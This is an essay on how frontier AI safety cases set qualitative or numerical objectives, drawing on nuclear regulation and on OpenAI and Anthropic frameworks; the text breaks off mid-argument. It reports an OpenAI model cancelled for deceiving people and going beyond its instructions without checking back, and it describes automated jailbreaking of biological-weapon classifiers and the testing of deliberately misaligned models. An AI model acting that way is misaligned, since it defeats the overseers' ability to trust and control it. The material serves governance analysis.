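# Qualitative and quantitative safety objectives in safety cases for frontier AI

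## Safety cases and the objectives they argue for

A safety case sets out a company's reasoning, and the evidence behind it, for believing that its system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways, usually because regulators require them before operation. In the last few years, researchers, governments and several AI companies have taken up the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. They worry that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyber attack, or could itself become hard to control.

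Most of the difficulty in making a safety case lies in defining "safe enough". The requirement that defines it is the objective of the safety case. A developer can state the objective in ordinary language, as a limit on what the model can do, or as a limit on the probability and size of the harm it causes. Reviewers can disagree indefinitely about whether a model meets an objective stated in ordinary language. They can check a limit on ability with a test, but checking a limit on harm requires an estimate of something that has not happened yet.

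### Where the practice came from

Safety cases began in British nuclear regulation. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a nuclear plant needs a licence. In 1992 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated nuclear sites, wrote that a licensee must submit a written demonstration of safety, the safety case, and keep it up to date. According to *Regulatory reform*, a short history by the consultancy Risktec, other hazardous industries in Britain and Europe took up the idea more widely only after the chemical accidents at Flixborough in 1974 and Seveso in 1976, and the European directive that followed them.

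On 6 July 1988, a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. The Cullen inquiry into the fire made 106 recommendations, the first of which was to require operators to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, 2018). Regulations made this a legal requirement in 1992 (HSE, *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992*, 1995).

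Before safety cases, assurance in such industries mostly meant following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the change to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics complained that rules gave a company little reason to assess its own system as a whole. A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

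It is hard to say whether this makes anything safer. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence for it, though practitioners mostly think safety cases work, and they cite critics who say the documents create a false sense of assurance. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people aboard. In *Zen and safety cases*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed the causes as hot pipes at 400 degrees in the bottom of the fuselage, a history of fuel leaks that had raised no concern, and an ageing aircraft whose retirement date kept changing. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the aircraft's safety case in 2004–5 and received a large volume of paperwork. British nuclear regulation has drawn a milder version of the same criticism. The *Nuclear Regulatory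 Review 2025* recommended that safety cases go back to being documents for the operator's own use and stop being "a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

### The four parts

Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and fill in each part for a hypothetical AI model.

The scope defines what the case covers. The imaginary model is a neural network with one trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers), and its developer used 10²⁶ arithmetic operations for the first and largest round of training. The scope also includes a release condition, which specifies who can use the model and how. Anyone with a free account can use it over the internet, while an AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. If the developer instead let people download the weights (the trained parameters),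 nobody could monitor the traffic and the developer would have to start the case again. The scope allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding, the software that people wrap around a model to let it use tools or work in steps, and for a limited amount of further training. Once the model exceeds these allowances, the developer must write a new case.

A safety case for a public AI model has to cover anything a user might type, which is a much wider scope than the single plant and site covered by a reactor's safety case. Buhl and colleagues accept that nobody can examine every possible route to harm individually, and they suggest that developers of more capable models may have to limit their safety cases to particular applications.

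The objectives are the requirements that the developer says the system meets. The arguments break each objective into smaller claims that, if all true, imply the objective is met. A reviewer has to check both that the smaller claims are true and that they do imply the objective. The evidence supports the smaller claims. For the imaginary model, it consists of a report identifying the risks, the results of an expert consultation, test results with the test code, a report from outside red-teamers (people the developer invites to attack the system), and a forecast of how much the model might improve after release.

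AI companies had safety frameworks, which look similar, before anyone asked them for safety cases. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for assessing and reducing severe risks across all its models, while a safety case concerns one model, released in one way. Sixteen companies promised to publish a framework under the Seoul commitments of 2024, and Buhl and colleagues counted four that had done so when they wrote: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic. A framework typically names some dangerous abilities, sets a level for each, and lists the extra precautions the company will take once a model reaches that level.

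Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case based on the framework must show that the model stays under every level the developer has set, and must also explain why staying under those levels implies that the risk is acceptable. The developer therefore has to defend the framework as well as comply with it. This is harder than it seems, and the example Buhl and colleagues give runs into the same difficulty.

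### Kinds of objective

A safety case for the imaginary model could argue for any of four kinds of objective. The first is a qualitative objective, stated in words, that the system does not pose unacceptable risk in the setting where people will use it. Buhl and colleagues treat "safe enough" and "does not pose unacceptable risk" as interchangeable, so this objective comes close to restating the question of whether the system is safe enough. But it covers every danger, so a reviewer could reject the case because of one that nobody had thought to measure.

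A capability threshold, a level of ability at which further safety measures are required, is much more definite. For the imaginary model, the corresponding objective might be that it cannot give a novice substantial help in producing a known pathogen. Testers can check this, at least roughly. It is a proxy objective because it concerns something related to risk that is easier to test than risk itself. It fits a little awkwardly with the definition of a safety case, because Buhl and colleagues insist that a case must ultimately be about outcomes. They give "the system design adheres to safety standards" as an example of an insufficient claim about a product. "The model scores below the threshold" is also a claim about a product, unless somebody connects the threshold to harm.

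A risk threshold defines the objective directly in terms of harm, by limiting the estimated likelihood of a harm of a given severity. For example, it might require that a model have less than a stated chance per year of causing a thousand deaths. The same threshold could apply to two developers with quite different safeguards. Applying it also requires deciding what counts as "causing" deaths, since some attacks would have succeeded without the model. The relevant measure is uplift, the improvement in an attacker's chances compared with not having the AI system.

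The remaining option is to argue that a system is at least as safe as what it replaces. Makers of self-driving cars commonly make this argument about human drivers, and the developer of the imaginary model could make it about the previous model. The developer would not have to justify an absolute level of risk, but the new model could meet this objective while being as unsafe as the old one. The fact that the old model has not yet caused a catastrophe is also weak evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes. Car makers have better evidence for their comparison because human drivers crash often enough to provide good statistics.

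Developers can combine these kinds of objectives. For example, a qualitative top-level objective can have one kind of sub-objective for cyber attacks and another kind for biological weapons. A capability limit can also be a claim in an argument for some other objective. A developer who promises only that a model will stay below a capability limit needs good tests. If the limit supports a promise about deaths, the developer also needs a reason to believe that the limit keeps deaths down.

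### From capability limits to one in ten million

The sketch uses the second arrangement. Buhl and colleagues set the verbal objective that the imaginary model "does not pose unacceptable risk in the deployment context", then define unacceptable risk as a probability of at least 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.

Although the objective concerns deaths per year, the supporting argument contains no probabilities of that sort. It is an inability argument, which holds that the system is safe because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues split that claim into several capability "red lines" and offer evidence from tests that the model crosses none of them.

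A little notation shows what has to go between them. Let E stand for the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths within the year, and let B stand for the model truly being below every red line. The objective requires P(E) to be less than 10⁻⁷. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(E) = P(E | B) × P(B) + P(E | not B) × P(not B).

The first term covers the case in which the tests were right. For this term to be small enough, a model below every red line must have less than about a one in ten million chance per year of causing the event. No test of the model can establish that by itself, because the chance depends on whether the red lines cover all the routes to a thousand deaths, how many people would try, and how much a model just under a line would help them. To estimate the chance, the developer needs a risk model, which describes the steps from a model's use or behaviour to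 harm and gives an estimate for each step where possible.

The second term covers the case in which the tests were wrong, because the testers prompted the model badly or because users later found a way to get more capability out of it. Suppose that a model above the red lines would have a one in a thousand chance per year of causing the event. The developer would then have to be at least 99.99% sure that its model is below the red lines, and even 99.99% would leave none of the 10⁻⁷ allowance for the first term. If that chance were one in a hundred, the developer would have to be at least 99.999% sure.

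None of the evidence listed for the imaginary model is an estimate of either term. The closest is the expert consultation that sets the red lines. If the experts drew the lines by asking how much ability would push the yearly risk past 10⁻⁷, their reasoning would be the missing step, and the safety case would need to include it. If they drew the lines where a model begins to look worrying, the number in the objective played no part in setting them, and the real objective is a capability threshold.

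Buhl and colleagues say that the sketch only illustrates what a case might look like, and they do not claim that a case of that shape would be sound, even for near-term systems. They also say that a developer must justify its choice of thresholds. Still, the sketch shows how easily a safety case can have a number in its top-level claim when nothing in the supporting argument bears on that number.

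### Three bands of risk

A single line between acceptable and unacceptable is not how most established industries do it. Buhl and colleagues describe the common arrangement as three regions: unacceptable risk, which a system must not exceed; a middle region in which the operator must get the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP; and a region of acceptable risk that calls for no further measures. The British version is the best known, and HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces it to a 1992 document on the tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations. (COMAH is the British regime for major accident hazards.)

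The test for the middle band comes from a mining case, Edwards v. National Coal Board. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to make the roof and sides of a mine road secure. It held, as HSE quotes it, that "it is the risk that has to be weighed against the measures necessary" to remove it. The comparison deliberately favours safety. Where accepted good practice does not settle the matter, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now regulates British nuclear sites, requires the operator to keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to the risk it removes (*Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, 2014).

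The bands come with figures. These are the ones in ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft of July 2026, all of them yearly:

| Risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker, from all sources | 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) | 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million) |
| Death of a member of the public, from all sources | 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million) |
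| Death of any one person from radiation accidents at the site | 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | 10⁻⁶ (1 in a million) |
| Radiation accidents at the site causing 100 or more deaths, immediate or eventual | 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) | 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) |

The frequency limits are higher for accidents that cause less harm. The upper boundary is once a year for accidents that give someone off the site a radiation dose of 0.1 to 1 millisievert, and once in ten thousand years for doses above 1,000 millisieverts.

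The figure in the AI sketch is strict by comparison. Its one in ten million is the point at which risk becomes unacceptable, whereas ONR uses the same frequency, for accidents with 100 or more deaths, as the point below which its inspectors stop pressing for improvements. Some of the difference arises because the sketch concerns events ten times as deadly. Multiplying deaths by probability gives 100 × 10⁻⁵, or one thousandth of a death per year, for ONR's upper boundary, and 1,000 × 10⁻⁷, or one ten-thousandth, for the sketch's. By that rough measure, the limit for the hypothetical model is ten times stricter than the limit for a British nuclear site. A stricter limit may be justified, since a widely used model reaches far more people than a reactor does, but Buhl and colleagues do not say how they chose the number. HSE wrote in the tolerability document, which ONR still publishes, that applying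 its approach to other industries did not mean applying precisely the same limits.

The British figures also do less work than a table of them suggests. The framework "has no legal status", in ONR's words, and exists to help inspectors decide where to look. An old plant above the upper boundary may go on running for a time if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term. And the legal duty to reduce risk continues below the lower boundary, which the usual three-band summary, including the one that Buhl and colleagues give, tends to leave out. Good engineering practice comes first, and the numbers come in as a check on it. A real case follows this order: EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, a part of the safety report for a proposed British reactor, compares calculated risks with the regulator's targets, and cites official guidance that meeting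 the lower one can be an important element of support for the wider ALARP argument. (PSA is probabilistic safety analysis, which combines the estimated frequencies of faults with the chances that the protections fail.)

European ALARA Network's *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* describes the bands as applying to risks "whether or not they are quantifiable". ONR tells inspectors that they may focus on the hazard (the thing capable of doing harm) more than on the probability when the hazard is high or knowledge of the risk is uncertain. A capability threshold for an AI model works in much the same way. The nuclear precedent therefore gives some support to proxies as well as to numerical limits.

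The new draft renames the lower boundary from "basic safety objective" to "regulatory focus level" because, as ONR (2026) explains in the consultation paper, it marks where inspectors should spend their time and is not a target for operators. The draft's values for deaths from accidents are the same as those in ONR's *Radiological Analysis for Fault Conditions* (2024), but the values may change. The government has told the UK Parliament that it will convene an independent expert panel to review the tolerability framework, and ONR intends to update its own framework once the panel reports.

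### The predicted move towards numbers

Buhl and colleagues expect AI safety cases to become more like nuclear ones. Over time, they write, objectives "could become more specific, quantitative, and directly based on risks". Early cases may use broad qualitative objectives, such as the absence of unacceptable risk. They may cover only a few key risk domains, or rely on proxies such as capability thresholds. As methods develop, objectives "should likely move towards direct measurements of risk" and could increasingly include sub-objectives for specific risks.

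Buhl and colleagues cover all of this in one paragraph, and they assert it more than they argue for it. It is not quite clear whether they are making a forecast or a recommendation, since "could" suggests a forecast and "should likely" could be either. The only precedent they offer is that nuclear regulation has sub-objectives of this sort, citing the American nuclear regulator's 1986 policy. They do not argue that methods for measuring AI risk will develop, or that an AI model is similar enough to a reactor for the precedent to apply.

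Combining points from elsewhere in their paper gives a better reason. If models keep improving, they will cross the capability thresholds, and developers will no longer be able to argue that their models are too weak to do serious harm. They will then need another objective, and the obvious candidate is a limit on the risk itself. But they would have to argue that safeguards hold or that the model reliably behaves well, and Buhl and colleagues say that no well-established methods yet exist for supporting such arguments. Numerical objectives would therefore become necessary at about the time when the risk was hardest to estimate. The British tolerability figures were easier to set because, as ONR notes, they could be based on actual industrial information.

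## The case for qualitative objectives

If developers have to argue about risk before anyone can measure it well, they will have to state their safety objectives in words, at least for now. One could defend this as a stopgap, but a more ambitious view is that developers should keep their main objective in words even once they have some numbers, and should judge all of their evidence together.

Safety engineers mostly use qualitative objectives already. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use the phrase "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers consider a system acceptably safe if using it does not pose an unacceptable risk of harm. This is close to the verbal objective that Buhl and colleagues wrote for their imaginary model. Someone still has to make the difficult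 decision about what risk is unacceptable.

### What a set of numbers would miss

Engineers normally narrow "acceptably safe" to make it manageable. According to Long, they specify the system's operating conditions and usually consider harm from its intended use, not from deliberate attacks. Neither restriction suits a general-purpose AI model, because its users decide what it is for and some of the worst harms developers worry about would come from deliberate attacks.

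Suppose a developer sets a numerical limit for each of four kinds of harm and shows that its model meets all four. The model's total risk also includes the risk of harms not on the list, and the developer has shown nothing about those. A qualitative objective, such as that the model "does not pose unacceptable risk", covers those harms too.

Risks that nobody listed in advance do turn up. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that failed in new ways when some of the company's staff began using it. The existing pre-release tests had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, began to monitor the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. If the objective had been to pass the existing tests, the model would presumably have met it. More broadly,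 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) argues in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress has outpaced several risk management practices, especially now that risks emerge earlier, while developers are still building the model.

This is a good argument, but a limited one. A verbal objective gives a reviewer grounds to reject the model after somebody finds an unlisted risk, but it does not help anybody find one. Until somebody does, a developer who promises "no unacceptable risk" knows as little about the unlisted risks as a developer with four numerical objectives.

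Another argument for qualitative objectives is that the evidence in a safety case may have no common unit. A developer may have test scores, a red-teaming report, the opinions of a few virologists, a record of incidents and a description of its security. To combine these into a probability, somebody has to decide how far each should move the estimate, and a verbal conclusion requires the same kind of judgement. If two reviewers accept every test result but disagree by a factor of ten about how many people would try to misuse the model, their risk estimates will also differ by a factor of ten. A reader who sees only one of the estimates will not know about the disagreement, but a page of reasoning might reveal it.

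A developer could publish the figure with its working, which would leave nothing hidden. The argument therefore counts more against numbers published without their working than against numbers in general.

### How OpenAI decides that a risk is acceptable

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives a fairly full account of how a company gets from mixed evidence to a conclusion stated in words. OpenAI (2026) announced the framework in May as an explanation of how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of the company's approach.

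OpenAI's process starts by defining the risks it is concerned with, which are foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from its most advanced models. These include the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI currently recognises four kinds of risk: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes tiers of capability for all of these except manipulation.

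Before release, OpenAI runs tests that measure proxies for risk. It sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a new tier. Some of the tests can help rule a tier out, but none can establish that a model has reached it. OpenAI therefore also considers red-teaming by human experts, consultations with specialists, and more demanding third-party evaluations.

OpenAI adds safety margins to its assessments. It treats whatever testers get out of a model in one round as the least that the model can do, because users may later find better prompts or build better software around it. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it merely could not rule this out. In August 2026 the company again showed that it was willing to act on incomplete evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "preliminary evidence"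 that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cyber attacks. OpenAI gave this evidence and an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as the two reasons why its work on monitoring, alignment and containment had become more urgent.

OpenAI's decision about whether a model has reached a capability threshold reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This judgment concerns only what the model can do. OpenAI decides afterwards whether to accept the residual risk, and it describes that decision more loosely. It reviews the tiers for each kind of risk, considers the scale and probability of harm, asks whether the safeguards are sufficient for that level of risk, and includes "appropriate safety margins". OpenAI may deploy the model if the residual risk is within acceptable levels, and otherwise does not deploy it without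 further safeguards.

In that case OpenAI has to write down why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable changes would undermine the reasoning. This draws on recommendations from an internal Safety Advisory Group and, where "available and appropriate", from outside experts. The written justification is probably the best feature, because later reviewers can hold the company to it. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI also promises to revise its report if something materially undermines the original reasoning, such as further training or a serious incident. Every six months it will consider whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

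The framework doesn't state what probability of harm is acceptable. OpenAI writes that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for every kind of risk except manipulation. Its published figure for severity, the 50 deaths or $1 billion, only determines which harms count. Suppose its staff estimated that one model had a 1 in 100 chance per year of contributing to such an incident, and that another had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Most people would guess that the company should reject the first model and could accept the second. But the published process requires neither decision, and an outsider could not guess the right decision for a model at 1 in 10,000.

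### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has moved away from fixed thresholds after trying them in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under earlier versions, a model that reached a higher capability threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic (2026) announced a third version in February 2026, partly to improve what had not worked. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gives one reason for the change. Because the consequences of crossing a threshold were so burdensome, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one, which could give a misleading picture of the risk.

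The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has three main parts: recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's own safety goals, and a series of Risk Reports. The recommendations still refer to capability thresholds, but GovAI describes their purpose as keeping catastrophic risks "reliably low", which is a qualitative objective.

The Risk Reports treat risk as a matter of degree. In the first, Anthropic set out to evaluate "the degree to which" its systems pose catastrophic risk in several categories, given what it knew about the models' capabilities and its own safeguards. It considered only a few especially salient risks. A conclusion about the degree of risk depends on evidence about what the models could do, how they tend to behave, and whether the safeguards would stop them or their users from causing catastrophic harm.

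Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of targets from the roadmap, shows how varied that evidence is. To test its safeguards against misuse, the company wanted to find jailbreaks (ways of getting past them) at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find them. It built an automated attacker and gave it the eight questions that the bounty hunters had faced, against three generations of the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The attacker beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It did in one or two days what had taken people weeks or months.

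That result is precise, but it would be hard to put into a risk estimate. It is good news about Anthropic's testing but also a sign that the classifiers have weaknesses. How much those weaknesses matter depends on whether Anthropic fixes them and who else could find them.

Evidence about the models' own behaviour comes from Anthropic's alignment assessments, which examine how a model tends to behave and, increasingly, what happens inside it. Anthropic has challenged its own arguments with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately misalign to see whether the assessment detects them, and has published the findings in Risk Reports. In October 2026 it admitted that it had done this "not as extensively as we had intended".

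Anthropic also checked a sample of its training data for serious conflicts with its constitution, the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely, and a later repeat again found nothing. The data may have been clean, or the checker may have missed some conflicts, since Anthropic had aimed to find only those that Claude itself could detect.

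There is no obvious way to combine 23 wins out of 24 and a data check that found nothing into a probability of catastrophe, so somebody at Anthropic has to read all the evidence and decide whether the risk is low. This is the most practical form of the argument for qualitative objectives, but it also shows why outsiders find such conclusions hard to check. Anthropic had promised to test its alignment arguments "thoroughly", which has no agreed measure, and outsiders learned that it had fallen short because Anthropic chose to tell them.

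Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the company's board, to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The reviewers have no numerical limit to check the report against, but they can say whether they would have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases and confirmed that it had cancelled a model's release for safety reasons.

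OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, but OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of capability.

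Much of the detail in OpenAI's training safety rules concerns the people who make the judgement. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The documentation has to cover how the team trains the model to behave well, isolates it from other systems, and monitors it. A colleague then looks for holes in the argument and independently assesses the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The argument goes to senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them.

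These seem like sensible ways to improve a judgement that nobody can yet replace with a measurement, but they depend on staff who are willing to disagree. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a published letter to the company's oversight bodies, the three (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) wrote that they feared communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, quoted the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

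OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report on the decision. The model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September, especially in handling tasks without human help. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI confirmed the cancellation after the *Journal* reported it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its original instructions without checking back.

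This is good evidence that a qualitative standard can stop a release. OpenAI gave up an important product shortly before launch, though no published numerical limit required it to. It is hard to think of a limit on deaths that would have had the same effect. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions could be a bad idea to release even if it never contributed to 50 deaths.

But outsiders could check very little. They did not know how much deception OpenAI would have tolerated or how far the model fell short of the standard. They also could not tell whether GPT-6 Astra had met the same standard a few weeks earlier. OpenAI promises in its framework to publish details of its assessments when a model launches, but GPT-6.1 Astra never launched. One cancellation is also weak evidence about how reliable the standard is, because the public does not hear about models that passed but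 should have failed.

### The grades that company frameworks received

The main objection to qualitative objectives is that companies can make them mean almost anything. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how vague companies' commitments are. The team works at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. It graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria it adapted from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process.

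Each company received a score on each criterion, from 0% if its framework did not mention the matter to 100% for the highest possible standard. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher gave the initial scores for three of the headings, another scored governance, and two more then reviewed all the scores. They considered only the frameworks, not other publications or internal practice.

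Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores for setting a risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a company is willing to accept, were lower still. Meta received 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other nine companies scored below 10%. The best scores on some of the individual criteria show where the weakness lies:

| What the framework should contain | Best score | Who earned it, or what was missing |
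|---|---|---|
| A risk tolerance, at least in words | 75% | Meta, for listing outcomes to prevent in each domain |
| A tolerance that combines severity with probability | 10% | Meta, OpenAI and Magic, for partial steps |
| Outside guidance on setting the tolerance | 10% | Google DeepMind, for referring to research and industry forums |
| Measurable targets for safeguards against misuse | 10% | No company gave, for example, a maximum success rate for jailbreaks |
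| Reasons why the safeguards keep risk below the tolerance | 50% | Google DeepMind, for linking security levels to threats |

OpenAI's score of 16% combines different results. The company scored at least 50% for describing its tolerance in words. It received only 10% for combining severity with probability, because it defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage but did not state what probability of such harm it would accept. Like almost every other company, it did not explain how it had set its tolerance.

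Stelling and colleagues accept a scenario described in words as a statement of risk tolerance, and Meta earned its 75% by specifying outcomes such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. They object to words like "severe" and "acceptable" when a company attaches no conditions to them. A company that does not state a tolerance still sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders cannot easily examine it.

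They also argue that an explicit standard makes it obvious when a company weakens it. For example, xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework. Its model Grok 4 exceeded them on cyber tests, and the final version of the framework, published in August 2025, left the thresholds out. People noticed because the draft was specific, whereas if it had only required risk to be "acceptable", nobody could have caught xAI relaxing its interpretation of the word. The same problem arises when a company judges its risk against that of its competitors, as OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed themselves to do, because the whole industry's standards can then fall together.

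The study has weaknesses. The scoring involves judgement, as its authors admit, and a company can score well for committing to a process that works badly. The criteria come from an earlier paper led by Campos, who is also one of the graders. SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, to write its framework. The grades also predate OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and the third version of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI might do better today on describing severe harm, but it would still lose marks for not giving a probability.

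In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) expects the problem to get worse if companies' permission to proceed begins to depend on safety cases. Westover argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers will therefore rely on "unprincipled judgements" while under great pressure to let progress continue. Westover thinks companies would then carry on much as before, but with the reviewers' approval.

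### What the companies can say in reply

The companies' best reply is that any probability they published today would be largely invented. Cohere makes a similar argument in its framework, which leaves out several kinds of risk because the company considers studies of their likelihood "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Stelling and colleagues provide some support for this argument. They found that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis. They suggest that governance can borrow from other industries, while risk analysis may need methods that researchers are still developing.

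Anthropic's experience with thresholds strengthens the reply. If a company is reluctant to declare that a model has crossed a capability threshold, it will also be reluctant to produce a risk estimate above a published limit. The estimate would probably be easier to adjust than a test result because it contains more assumptions. Westover's objection also applies to both kinds of objective. If nobody knows how to show that a dangerous model is safe, a numerical safety case would also rest on unprincipled judgements, which would be harder to see.

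The companies can also say that their frameworks understate what they do in practice. OpenAI scored 16% for its risk tolerance but still cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. This is a fair point, but outsiders still cannot predict or check what a company will decide, which is the central complaint. Nobody could have worked out from OpenAI's published documents that GPT-6 Astra would pass and its successor would fail.

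The reply is a convincing argument against having to publish a probability now, but it does not excuse the other low scores. A company can say which outcomes it refuses to accept, whom it consulted, and how it settled on its tolerance without measuring anything. It can also publish the test results for a model it has shelved, and say what results would have changed its decision, without giving a probability. OpenAI already has to record what would invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. If it published that record for each model, outsiders could at least see when the company had departed from its own reasoning.

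## The case for capability thresholds as proxies for risk

A capability threshold gives outsiders something more concrete to check than a company's own judgement that a risk is acceptable. Developers can also use one when they cannot yet put a credible probability on catastrophe, because they can test what a model can do before releasing it.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare limits on capability with limits on training compute and on risk itself. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk. Developers can count operations easily and forecast the count before training starts, but it is a very imperfect guide to danger. Risk is what people care about, but estimates of it are still highly unreliable. Capability tracks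 risk better than compute does, and developers can evaluate it more easily than risk.

### From a route to harm to a test score

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how the method works for biological weapons. OpenAI bases its High threshold in biology on a route to harm in which a model gives meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known severe threat.

The company then hypothesises that one of the main obstacles normally facing such a person is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge (what practitioners know but rarely write down) and the ability to work out why an experiment has failed. So it runs four tests of those skills and draws on earlier studies of whether models help people in a real laboratory.

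For each of these tests, OpenAI bases the cut-off score, which it calls an indicative threshold, on the performance of human experts. On a set of 322 virology questions, for example, 36 experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set the cut-off at 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of expert scores, and Astra scored 56%.

As one of its safety margins, OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, because Astra often refuses to answer questions about dangerous biology, which lowers its score without making it less knowledgeable. On a test of tacit knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% cut-off. Astra ended up above the cut-off on three of four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, while noting that further laboratory studies might change the conclusion.

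The last step is to decide which safeguards the result requires. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold, and a separate Safeguards Report covers how the company will protect against misuse and check that the protections work.

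### How a low score becomes a safety argument

If the model does badly on the tests, the same procedure produces an inability argument. OpenAI made one for Astra at the Critical level in biology. A model reaches that level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the full engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI used four tests of biological design, three of them new:

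| What the model has to predict | Cut-off for Critical | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a viral shell will package | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How single changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations will appear as a virus and its bacterial host evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

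The scores are on different scales, so they can't be compared with each other. Where OpenAI reported results for both the standard model and a version not trained to refuse, the table gives the better one. Astra missed every cut-off, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

The reasoning has a simple logical form:

1. If the model could cause the harm, it would have ability A.
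2. If it had ability A, it would score at least s on the test.
3. It scored less than s.
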